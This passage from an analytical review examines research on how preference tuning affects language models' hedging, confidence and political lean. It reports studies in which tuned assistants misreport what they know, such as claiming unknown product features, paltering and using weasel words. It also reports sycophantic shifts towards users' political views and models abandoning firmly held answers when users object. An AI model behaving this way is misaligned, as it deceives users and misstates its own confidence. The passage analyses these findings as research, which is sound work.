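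That asymmetry may be harmless on the questions in PARETO. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that turn on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Evasiveness learned on the first kind of question would be a fault only if it spread to the second. PARETO also contains no neutral factual questions, so it can't show whether people prefer firm answers about subjects like chemistry, which is the other half of the mechanism. The evidence for that half is still the general finding that raters and reward models mildly disfavour weakeners.

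### Political answers before and after tuning

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with several rounds of DPO. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on political, historical, scientific and everyday subjects. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the tuned model gave a neutral description of the proposal. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model called it "a complex and sensitive topic" and began listing arguments for each side.

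Part of this change has little to do with hedging. The base model continues documents, so it wrote about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice. Training it to answer as an assistant would remove that voice even if raters had no opinion about political caution. The comparison also combines supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so it can't show which introduced the balanced style.

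The everyday prompts suggest that the tuned model hedges on more than politics. Asked for the best way to cook a steak, the base model simply recommended searing it and finishing it in the oven. The tuned model first called it "a matter of personal preference", then gave general guidelines. Tam uses the steak prompt as a control, because both models gave similar cooking advice, and describes the tuned model's output on all 84 prompts as neutral and many-sided. If that description holds for the scientific prompts too, tuning may have taught this model to qualify its answers in general.

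Tam also looked for what had changed inside the model. Tam had used tweets by members of Congress to identify a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Pushing the base model towards partisan features made its writing more partisan. The same push moved the tuned model's internal state by the same amount, but its answers stayed balanced. In this model, tuning left the partisan associations in place and changed whether they affected its answers. This makes it more plausible that the caution is purely a verbal habit, although the experiment measured partisanship, not the model's confidence in any claim.

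Well-supported claims that have become political are the hardest test for this view, because an assistant has good reason to be firm about them. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. On climate change, five of the six held the same position whatever politics the user had revealed, even though several avoided taking a side on abortion. This suggests most current assistants can distinguish a settled question from a contested one. But an assistant can accept the consensus on climate change and still word it more cautiously than an equally strong finding in chemistry, so selective hedging remains possible.

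### Weasel words after RLHF

People might most naturally cite *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) for this view, because it tested the same models before and after RLHF on political and other prompts. It uses Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, as DeVilling does, and measures bullshit in two ways.

The first is a Bullshit Index, which compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. Let p be the probability the model gives to a statement, and let y be 1 if it tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Then

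Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (average p when y is 1 − average p when y is 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements that the model calls true. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls the first and third true instead, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score near zero, because its claims would depend on its beliefs as much as an honest model's do.

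The index measures indifference to truth, and it cannot measure hedging, because it treats every claim as a flat yes or no. The second measure comes closer. Liang and colleagues had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, check each answer for four kinds of misleading language:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance, such as calling a car stylish and full of adventure.
- Paltering uses true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its high risks.
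- Weasel words avoid commitment, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Unverified claims assert something confidently without support.

To compare models before and after RLHF, they used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models tuned on shopping conversations to satisfy the customer. On the shopping task, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They then counted the four kinds of language in answers to three sets of prompts, on shopping, general advice and politics. The table shows the increase in the share of answers containing each kind.

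| Kind of language | Shopping | General advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 points | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

Weasel words rose by almost the same amount on political prompts (9.8 points) as on general advice (9.9), but they should have risen more on politics if tuning made models evasive there in particular. In both sets they rose more than any other kind of language, though only narrowly on general advice, while in shopping they rose the least. The models had learned from customers who wanted a television or a vacuum cleaner, and none of those raters had a political answer to object to. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how raters react to politics, and it can't test the mechanism in the two-camp example. It does show that habits learned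 while selling can spread to other subjects.

In tests of five finished assistants, Liang and colleagues found weasel words in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to political-opinion prompts and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's, with the other three models in between. They did not test earlier versions of these models, so the figures show that political answers were often vague but not what caused the vagueness. The 47-point gap between the two assistants is also far larger than the 9.8-point rise after RLHF.

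Even the high level is difficult to interpret. The political prompts come from *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) and mix opinion questions, statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and conspiracy theories. Many have no factual answer that an assistant could justifiably state firmly. The instructions to the AI judge also listed "some", "many", "might" and "could" as typical weasel words, so it could count against an assistant to say, accurately, that a policy might raise prices.

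When ten people judged each of 30 answers from the general-advice set, they barely agreed on weasel words. Krippendorff's α was 0.03, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the other categories it ranged from 0.11 to 0.18. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict on weasel words 83% of the time, but a high match was easy to achieve because most answers fell into the same category. In a follow-up study, participants endorsed the judge's decisions on weasel words in 90% of individual verdicts, but only after reading its reasoning, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge probably influenced them.

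*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* used a narrower standard, counting direct answers without unnecessary hedging. GPT-4 gave such answers to 88.6% of questions about voting and 64.6% of questions about universal rights. Claude was the most cautious and often avoided questions the researchers expected it to answer. These results suggest some political hedging is excessive, but again they come from finished assistants and lack a neutral comparison.

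### Fewer admissions of doubt, more vagueness

*Machine Bullshit* reports that RLHF increases vague qualification, while evidence from OpenAI's GPT-3 family indicates that it reduces weakeners. Both findings can be right, because a model can admit uncertainty less often while becoming vaguer. Liang and colleagues observed both changes in one experiment, in which they gave the shopping assistant no information about a product's key feature and recorded what it told the customer.

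| Llama 3 8B's claim when the feature was unknown | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Unknown or uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks the feature | 16.8% | 5.8% |

After RLHF, admissions of ignorance almost disappeared, while weasel words on the shopping task rose by 26.8 points. In one conversation, a customer insisted on a television with HDR, a display feature that the assistant's product information did not specify for any of the three models. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended one set but said it was not certain the set had HDR and suggested checking the specifications. After RLHF, it answered that two of the sets were "likely to have HDR capability" and later that they "might" meet the requirement.

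Both answers are qualified, but only in the first does the assistant say it doesn't know. "Likely" implies that it has some reason to expect HDR. The reward explains the change well enough, because a customer who wants to buy is happier with a vague suggestion than with an admission of ignorance, and the suggestion is hard to call false. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues also found that the model's internal beliefs deteriorated less than its reports of them, so the training seems mainly to have affected what it said.

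A word like "might" can honestly report that a speaker is unsure, or it can dodge a question the speaker could answer, and the wording alone doesn't always show which. The difference is whether the speaker qualifies claims when there is reason to doubt them and stops when the answer is known. Researchers who count only phrases like "I'm not sure" will find that RLHF makes assistants bolder, while those who count only phrases like "many believe" will find that it makes assistants more evasive.

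This distinction brings the present view closer to the view that tuning makes assistants too confident everywhere. A political answer that opens with "this is a complex topic" and lists two sets of arguments contains no weakener, because it never gives a probability for any claim. Raters could dislike "I'm not sure" on every subject and still reward that opening on politics. An assistant trained on their choices would rarely admit doubt, and on political questions it would describe the debate instead of committing to an answer. A reader would learn little from either habit about how well the evidence supported a particular claim.

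### Whether the distortion favours one side

The two-camp example predicts that a lopsided pool of raters will produce lopsided hedging. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor one political side. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair matched on topic and similar in style and length. Three publicly available reward models then scored the statements. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning ones, and the gap was wider for the larger models, but the models also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

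Fulay and colleagues tested whether subjective human preferences caused the lean by training new reward models on factual truth alone. They trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday truths. The training data contained very little political material, and the researchers removed what they found. The new models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 cases. A very simple model that saw only short runs of words did not show the same pattern on three of the four datasets, so differences in style seem unlikely to explain most of the result.

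The political lean varied widely by topic. In the ordinary reward models, it was strongest on climate change and animal rights, and it reversed on taxes. For the truth-trained models, adding the overall effect to each topic's own effect gives a left lean of 0.23 reward points on labour unions and 0.07 on climate change, and a right lean of 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that training models to be harmless and honest predictably makes them lean left. Developers interpret harmlessness as avoiding prejudice, exclusion and injury, which progressives emphasise, and they give no comparable instruction to honour authority, loyalty or tradition. Honesty means following the best evidence, and Hagendorff holds that people on the far right more often reject that evidence on subjects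 such as climate change and vaccines. A model that gave fringe claims equal weight would look more neutral but be less honest. He therefore thinks that calling the lean a bias misunderstands the purpose of alignment.

If the evidence on a set of questions favours one party's beliefs, an accurate assistant will agree with that party more often, and forcing it to hedge equally on both sides' claims would make it less accurate. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support, and suggests that their truth-trained models probably leaned left because they reflected scientific consensus on issues like climate. But the results by topic fit that explanation poorly. The models leaned left much more on labour unions, where no similar consensus settles which side is right, than on climate change, and they leaned right on the death penalty.

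Other research casts doubt on this "inevitability". *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of models from two developers on scenarios involving China. Tuning multiplied the odds of siding with China by about 25 for Alibaba's Qwen and cut them by a factor of about ten for the French company Mistral's model. The scenarios concerned geopolitics rather than the left-right divide, but the opposite results show that the direction of a political lean can depend on who does the tuning. A preamble acknowledging valid perspectives on both sides made very little difference to either model's choice, so neutral wording can evidently accompany a strong preference.

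Some of the measured lean may come from the tests themselves. Tam points out that agree-or-disagree questionnaires keep a model from giving the balanced answer it otherwise would. Models may also adapt their answers to the kind of person likely to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models moved right when told that the asker was a conservative Republican, and moved left much less in the opposite case. Those that started furthest left tended to move right the most. This is hard to explain if the models hold fixed left-wing positions, although a correlation across six models is weak evidence.

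An overall lean can also hide differences between issues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scales as American voters, judges and members of Congress. Models that looked moderate on average often combined strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others. People's reactions in PARETO were similarly mixed, with most default answers pleasing liberals more overall, but most of those on school vouchers and hate speech pleasing conservatives more.

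None of these studies shows that tuning makes assistants hedge more on one side's factual claims. A reward model that scores left-leaning statements higher might train an assistant to assert them plainly and hedge on right-leaning ones, as the lopsided pool does in the invented example. It might equally train the assistant to argue for the left in cautious language. To tell which happens, researchers would need to compare the scores for firm and hedged versions of two equally well-supported claims, one favored by the left and one by the right. Fulay and colleagues paired left-leaning statements with right-leaning ones but did not vary how firmly either was worded.

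## The view that the pattern depends on the model, the evidence and the user

On this view, training can raise or lower the confidence an assistant expresses. The same assistant may overstate one claim and hedge on another, depending on how clear the evidence is and what the user has said, and two assistants may make opposite errors on the same question. Averaging results across users, or across neutral and political questions, can hide opposite errors.

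Researchers can test this view by keeping a well-supported claim fixed and changing only the user. An assistant that generally hedges on controversial subjects should become more tentative when the user expresses doubt.

### Three models and a sceptical user

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, on which many members of the public reject a strong scientific consensus. Some prompts asked about an established fact, such as the human cause of recent warming, while others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Each came in five phrasings, with a remark that made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon reports a total of 135,000 single-turn answers, but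 the paper's breakdown multiplies out to 202,500.

An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 and found almost no difference between the conditions. Nearly all the answers supported the consensus, and very few showed false balance. Cheon therefore relied on a finer measure, how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as comparable.

On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus assertion rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its use of hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054, and it softened its tone but kept its position. Mistral's rate rose by only 0.002. Expressing concern about the subject made almost no difference to any of the models, so Llama and Qwen were responding to the user's doubt rather than to emotion in general.

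These results contradict the simplest form of selective hedging, in which controversy alone makes an assistant cautious. Llama may not have sounded three times as sure, though, because some of the extra phrases may simply have answered the user's objection. "Scientists overwhelmingly agree" is a natural reply to someone who doubts that they do. A separate judge's comparisons of matched pairs of Llama's answers showed a real shift, but a much smaller one than the word counts suggest. The judge picked the answer written for the strong sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

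Llama's behaviour also varied by subject. When the user was strongly sceptical, its rate of consensus assertions on climate rose by 0.112 on factual questions and 0.133 on myths. On vaccines, the rate rose by only 0.049 on factual questions and fell by 0.050 on myths, so Llama rebutted vaccine myths less firmly. That fall fits selective hedging, because Llama asserted the consensus less often even though the evidence is strong. But the subject alone can't explain the difference between climate and vaccines, since Qwen's answers to factual questions changed by almost the same amount on vaccines (0.061) as on climate (0.065).

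The pattern changed again in longer conversations. Cheon let sceptical remarks about climate build up over five turns, ending with talk of a conspiracy. Llama's average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score fell by 0.38 on factual questions and rose by 0.50 on myths. Qwen's overall score fell by 0.22, while Mistral's, which had barely changed after a single sceptical remark, rose by 0.17. Cheon used only a modest number of prompts for this part, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

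Cheon tested whether each model's internal activity reflected the user's scepticism by training a simple classifier to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones using that activity alone. The classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stayed firm because it largely failed to detect the doubt, and that such firmness could easily disappear in other conditions. However, the classifier may have picked up the wording of the sceptical remarks rather than a grasp of the user's attitude, and an attempt to show that this internal signal causes the behaviour was inconclusive.

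The experiment included no untuned versions of the models, so it can't show whether preference tuning produced any of these habits. Larger assistants may also behave differently. But Timoneda found that five of six assistants held their position on climate change whatever the user's politics, which suggests that steadiness on this subject isn't limited to small models.

Comparisons with base models are rare, and their results depend on what researchers count. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that base models used far fewer phrases expressing a degree of confidence than instruction-tuned models on the same questions. A total count can't show whether the tuned models sounded more doubtful or more certain. The tuned models may also have used more of these phrases because they were better at following a request to state their confidence in words.

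### When the evidence is missing or unclear

A well-calibrated assistant should become less certain as the evidence gets weaker. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested whether assistants do this when they explain what political parties stand for. They used official questionnaires from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, in which parties say whether they agree with a policy and why. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about a party's position and gave them a passage of evidence. In some versions they removed the passage, made it vague, added one that contradicted it, surrounded it with irrelevant text or replaced it with an opposing party's position.

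Three AI judges answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it took a definite stance and whether it mentioned the limits of the evidence. Peters and colleagues combined these answers into a score for accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence. The table gives the average German scores for the three models.

| Evidence supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clear | 97% |
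| Missing | 86% |
| Vague | 85% |
| Contradictory | 80% |

Irrelevant text and a substituted position changed the score by at most one point. Because the models rarely failed on impartiality, the combined scores understate how much accuracy and appropriate confidence fell when the evidence was unclear.

The three models handled missing evidence differently. GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position and got a perfect score. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory, which lowered their scores to 83% and 74%. Their answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count such answers as failures because the answers go beyond the evidence. But their prompts did not forbid outside knowledge, and answers that are labelled as unsourced and are right 93% of the time may serve a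 voter better than no answer. Whether such an answer is overconfident depends on how firmly the model words it.

When the evidence was vague, only 61% of answers mentioned that it was limited, and about a quarter added unsupported claims. When two passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often adopted the position in the first one in the German test, while Claude mentioned both but covered neither fully. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch test. Models therefore admitted uncertainty fairly reliably when they had no passages to read, but much less reliably when the passages were vague or contradictory.

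The results also depended on the party. With no evidence, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the German left-wing party Die Linke than on the other parties because it was more likely to answer from memory. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", answers based on vague evidence improved slightly for most parties, but GPT's and Qwen's answers about BSW, a newer party, got worse. Peters and colleagues suspect that what a model already knows about a party affects whether it detects a gap in the evidence, though they infer this from the answers and did not measure it directly.

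The results show that political subject matter doesn't always make assistants cautious. They are weaker evidence against selective hedging than they may seem, because supporters of rival parties can agree about what a manifesto says. A firm statement about what higher taxes would do may be more likely to annoy someone than a firm statement that a party wants them. The benchmark also has no neutral questions for comparison, and no people checked the AI judges' verdicts.

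### Fact-checking political claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested claims more likely to provoke disagreement. They asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. The six ratings ranged from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models could also choose "Not enough information".

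Without supporting material, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating 27% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 matched it 42% of the time. Both would have scored higher on a true-or-false test, because here a model got no credit for choosing "False" when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire". When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which included the ratings, the two models matched 86% and 87% of them.

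The seventh option, "Not enough information", shows how well the models detected a lack of evidence. DeVerna and colleagues analysed it only for the runs with summaries, and counted the evidence as sufficient if the article about that claim was among those supplied. This was so for about 97% of claims, so a model should have chosen the option about 3% of the time. On average, the models chose it about 10% of the time. At least seven in ten of these choices were therefore unnecessary, and the models also missed many of the cases that did call for it.

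The models were therefore too cautious on some claims and too confident on others in the same test, as this view predicts. Their overall accuracy in deciding when to choose "Not enough information" was high, but a model that never chose it would have scored 97%.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the research, warns that a model that confidently mislabels a claim could reinforce misinformation. But the study recorded which label each model chose, not how certain its explanation sounded. The analysis also doesn't show how often models that weren't given summaries guessed when they should have admitted ignorance. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and every claim came from a political fact-checker, so there is no neutral group for comparison.

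### Missing caveats and changing answers

An answer can also be overconfident because of what it leaves out. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple factual queries, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff assessed the answers on criteria that included accuracy, openness about uncertainty, and consistency from day to day.

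Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive questions. But several chatbots described rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and others presented old figures or policies as current. These statements were too strong and needed a specific qualification, such as "in England" or "as of last year". A general opening such as "this is a complex issue" would have made the answer sound more careful without correcting it. Omitting a needed qualification is a different fault from using the weasel words that Liang and colleagues counted in political answers, and a chatbot could easily do both at once.

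The inconsistent answers can also show overconfidence. Full Fact's daily questions resemble the repeated sampling that researchers use to estimate a model's internal confidence, although a chatbot's answers may also change because its developers update it or because new information appears online. If a chatbot plainly states conflicting things on Sunday and Monday when the facts haven't changed, at least one of the statements was overconfident, but a user who asks only once won't see the conflict.

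These faults occurred on civic questions where the view that tuning makes assistants evasive predicts too much hedging. They are hard to generalise from because there were only 22 questions, and the omissions may come from gaps in knowledge rather than from tone.

### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Preference tuning could make an assistant's confidence depend on the user through sycophancy, which means telling people what they seem to want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and optimizing answers for reward-model scores sometimes made them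 less truthful.

In the two-camp example, this could make expressed confidence depend on the user's camp. On the charged claim, Camp A preferred the firm answer and Camp B the hedged one. If users now reveal their camp and raters judge each answer as that user would, the firm version wins 60% of comparisons for users in Camp A, and the hedged version wins 67.5% for users in Camp B. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely before tuning, the ideal tuned model would give Camp A the firm answer about 98% of the time and Camp B the hedged one more than 99% of the time.

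The claim and the evidence are the same for both, but the assistant would be blunt with people who agree and evasive with people who disagree. A researcher who asked without saying which side they were on would usually see it hedge, and might wrongly conclude that it is evasive about politics with everyone. Real raters often judge answers to other people's prompts, so they may not take the user's side as fully as this example assumes.

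In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to the released assistants. Base models seldom dropped an answer because the user objected, but all the post-trained versions showed this behaviour. Since post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning may not be the only cause.

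Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly each model held its answer before the user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones, so users could learn very little from a model's backing down about how sure it had been. This is a distortion of expressed confidence in the strict sense, because what the model says doesn't reflect its internal confidence.

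However, not all models move towards the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy. Some prompts included a first-person opinion from the user, and others described the user's political type. Three AI judges scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The table shows how much further right the answers were for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones.

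| Model | User states an opinion | Prompt gives only a political type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −5.2 | 15.8 |

Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, moved strongly towards a user's presumed views when given the user's political type, but away from an opinion that a user stated openly. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to one cue tended to respond least to the other. A study that used only stated opinions would therefore have ranked the models very differently from one that used only political types.

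A stated opinion also made answers more one-sided. The share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%, and the share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%. These answers could sound more certain even without added words like "certainly", because they gave the reader fewer reasons for doubt. The prompts asked for an opinion, which may have encouraged one-sided answers. In a check of 100 answers, the AI judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63).

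How firmly the user speaks can also matter. *SWAY* (2026) varied both the strength of a user's claim and its grammatical form. On a set of questions that call for long answers, three Claude models moved away from the user's view when the user phrased a strong claim as a question. On a set of personal moral dilemmas, all the models moved towards the user's view in every form tested, but they moved least when the claim was phrased as a question.

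Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) urge caution about this literature in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and point out that the research doesn't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A change of answer also isn't always a fault, because an objection can contain information and an assistant should become less certain after hearing a good argument.

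### Loaded words and assumptions

Users can reveal their politics without stating an opinion. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one part of the experiment, they changed only the politically loaded words in a question, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". In another, they built an assumption into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. They use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's answers towards the politics of the prompt.

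Using each side's wording moved answers an average of 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale, and using each side's assumptions moved them 1.14 points apart. Changing the loaded words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs among seven open-weight models, and in an average of 4.2% among three closed models. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

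The models also adapted their answers to users who said they were liberal or conservative. The gap between answers to the two groups ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. A user's race, gender, age and education had much less effect. Gemini often gave no usable rating when the prompt described a user, and this happened more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. This resembles evasiveness on political subjects that varies with who is asking.

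These figures measure support for policies, not confidence in facts. A shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" might reflect less certainty or a milder preference, and the scale can't distinguish them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also say that their experiment can't identify which stage of training causes the shifts. Associations between words and political camps could come from pretraining, while adapting to a user's stated politics could come from preference tuning. The sensitivity to wording also causes measurement error, since researchers who word a question differently may get a different answer.

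### Variation and a common tendency

Large differences between models don't by themselves rule out a common tendency. Cheon's three models differed greatly in how much they responded to doubts about climate change, but none of them asserted the consensus less in a single answer. Reversals within one model are stronger evidence for this view, because a single tendency towards confidence or caution can't easily explain them. Examples include Llama's firmer rebuttals of climate myths and weaker rebuttals of vaccine myths, and Kimi's opposite responses to a user's opinion and political type.

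Assistants could still hedge selectively despite this variation, because none of these experiments matched political claims with neutral ones. The models that Peters and colleagues tested, for example, might have been even more confident about vague evidence on a neutral subject. The results count against the idea that politics always makes assistants cautious, but not against a smaller average difference between the two kinds of claim.

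## The view that developers' rules and accuracy tests are responsible, rather than raters

On this view, the distortion comes from developers' decisions about how an assistant should handle contested subjects and which tests it should do well on. Written rules about balance could make an assistant evasive on political subjects such as immigration. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" could train it to guess, and so to be overconfident, on questions that have a right answer, such as those in chemistry. Both could happen even if raters had no preference about tone. Developers would have to rewrite the rules and change the scoring to correct the distortion, and recruiting different raters would do little good.

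### What the written rules ask for

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, treats factual and moral questions differently in its 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). On a factual question, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually describe the laws, norms and range of views without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, and the assistant should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

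OpenAI also prohibits needless hedging. Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, the assistant should answer "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". For example, it breaks this rule if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and it calls the question complex and mentions many differing perspectives. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, however, it may call the topic complex and then give both sides' arguments. The model has to judge which kind of question it is answering. Neither example helps much with disputed empirical claims, because both questions are about what people should do.

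Another rule is that the assistant should divide its attention between views according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If "acceptance" means acceptance among experts, the two standards give the same result on a subject such as human-caused warming. If it also means acceptance among the public, the sceptical case gets more attention than the evidence justifies.

OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy shows how balance can obscure the evidence. It states that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that opponents suggest they could discourage investment. Economists have studied both effects, but the answer doesn't indicate how large or well established either one is. A model that learned from such examples would tend to attribute empirical claims to political camps, a habit close to what Liang and colleagues counted as weasel words.

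OpenAI's rule on uncertainty applies to every subject. The assistant should mention its doubts when they would, or should, affect what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. It should normally use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. OpenAI gives this rule less authority than its rule on objectivity, which only an explicit instruction can override. Contextual cues or a user's history are enough to override the rule on uncertainty.

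OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order doesn't settle how much doubt justifies a hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a developer scores them 10, 8, 0, −8 and −16, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected scores are

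plain answer = 10p − 16(1 − p) = 26p − 16

hedged answer = 8p − 8(1 − p) = 16p − 8

no answer = 0

The assistant then scores best by declining to answer when p is below 50%, hedging between 50% and 80%, and answering plainly above 80%. If the scores are instead 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, hedging is never the best choice, because answering plainly scores better whenever p is above 50% and declining scores better whenever it is below. Two developers could therefore use the same ranking and end up with assistants that sound very different.

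OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters because people often build disputed claims into their questions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when asked but should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

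In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The older version's question about tall people and sports has the same weakness. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address as an aim. The more a developer relies on a model's judgment, the harder it is to predict from the rules how the model will word a disputed claim.

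In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic writes that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior". Mowshowitz points out in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the constitution includes calibration as a component of honesty. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic also regards deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

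In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested political questions and generally to keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence is meant mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it, and Anthropic explicitly rules out false balance. This addresses selective hedging more directly than OpenAI's rule on proportion does, because it doesn't depend on whether the public accepts a claim.

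xAI, which makes Grok, has published some of its system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. In July 2025, as PolitiFact reported, the company told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The proviso ties firmness to evidence, but only the politically incorrect claims get this encouragement. A model that followed the instruction might state them more readily than equally well-supported claims that offend nobody.

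### How far the rules affect the answers

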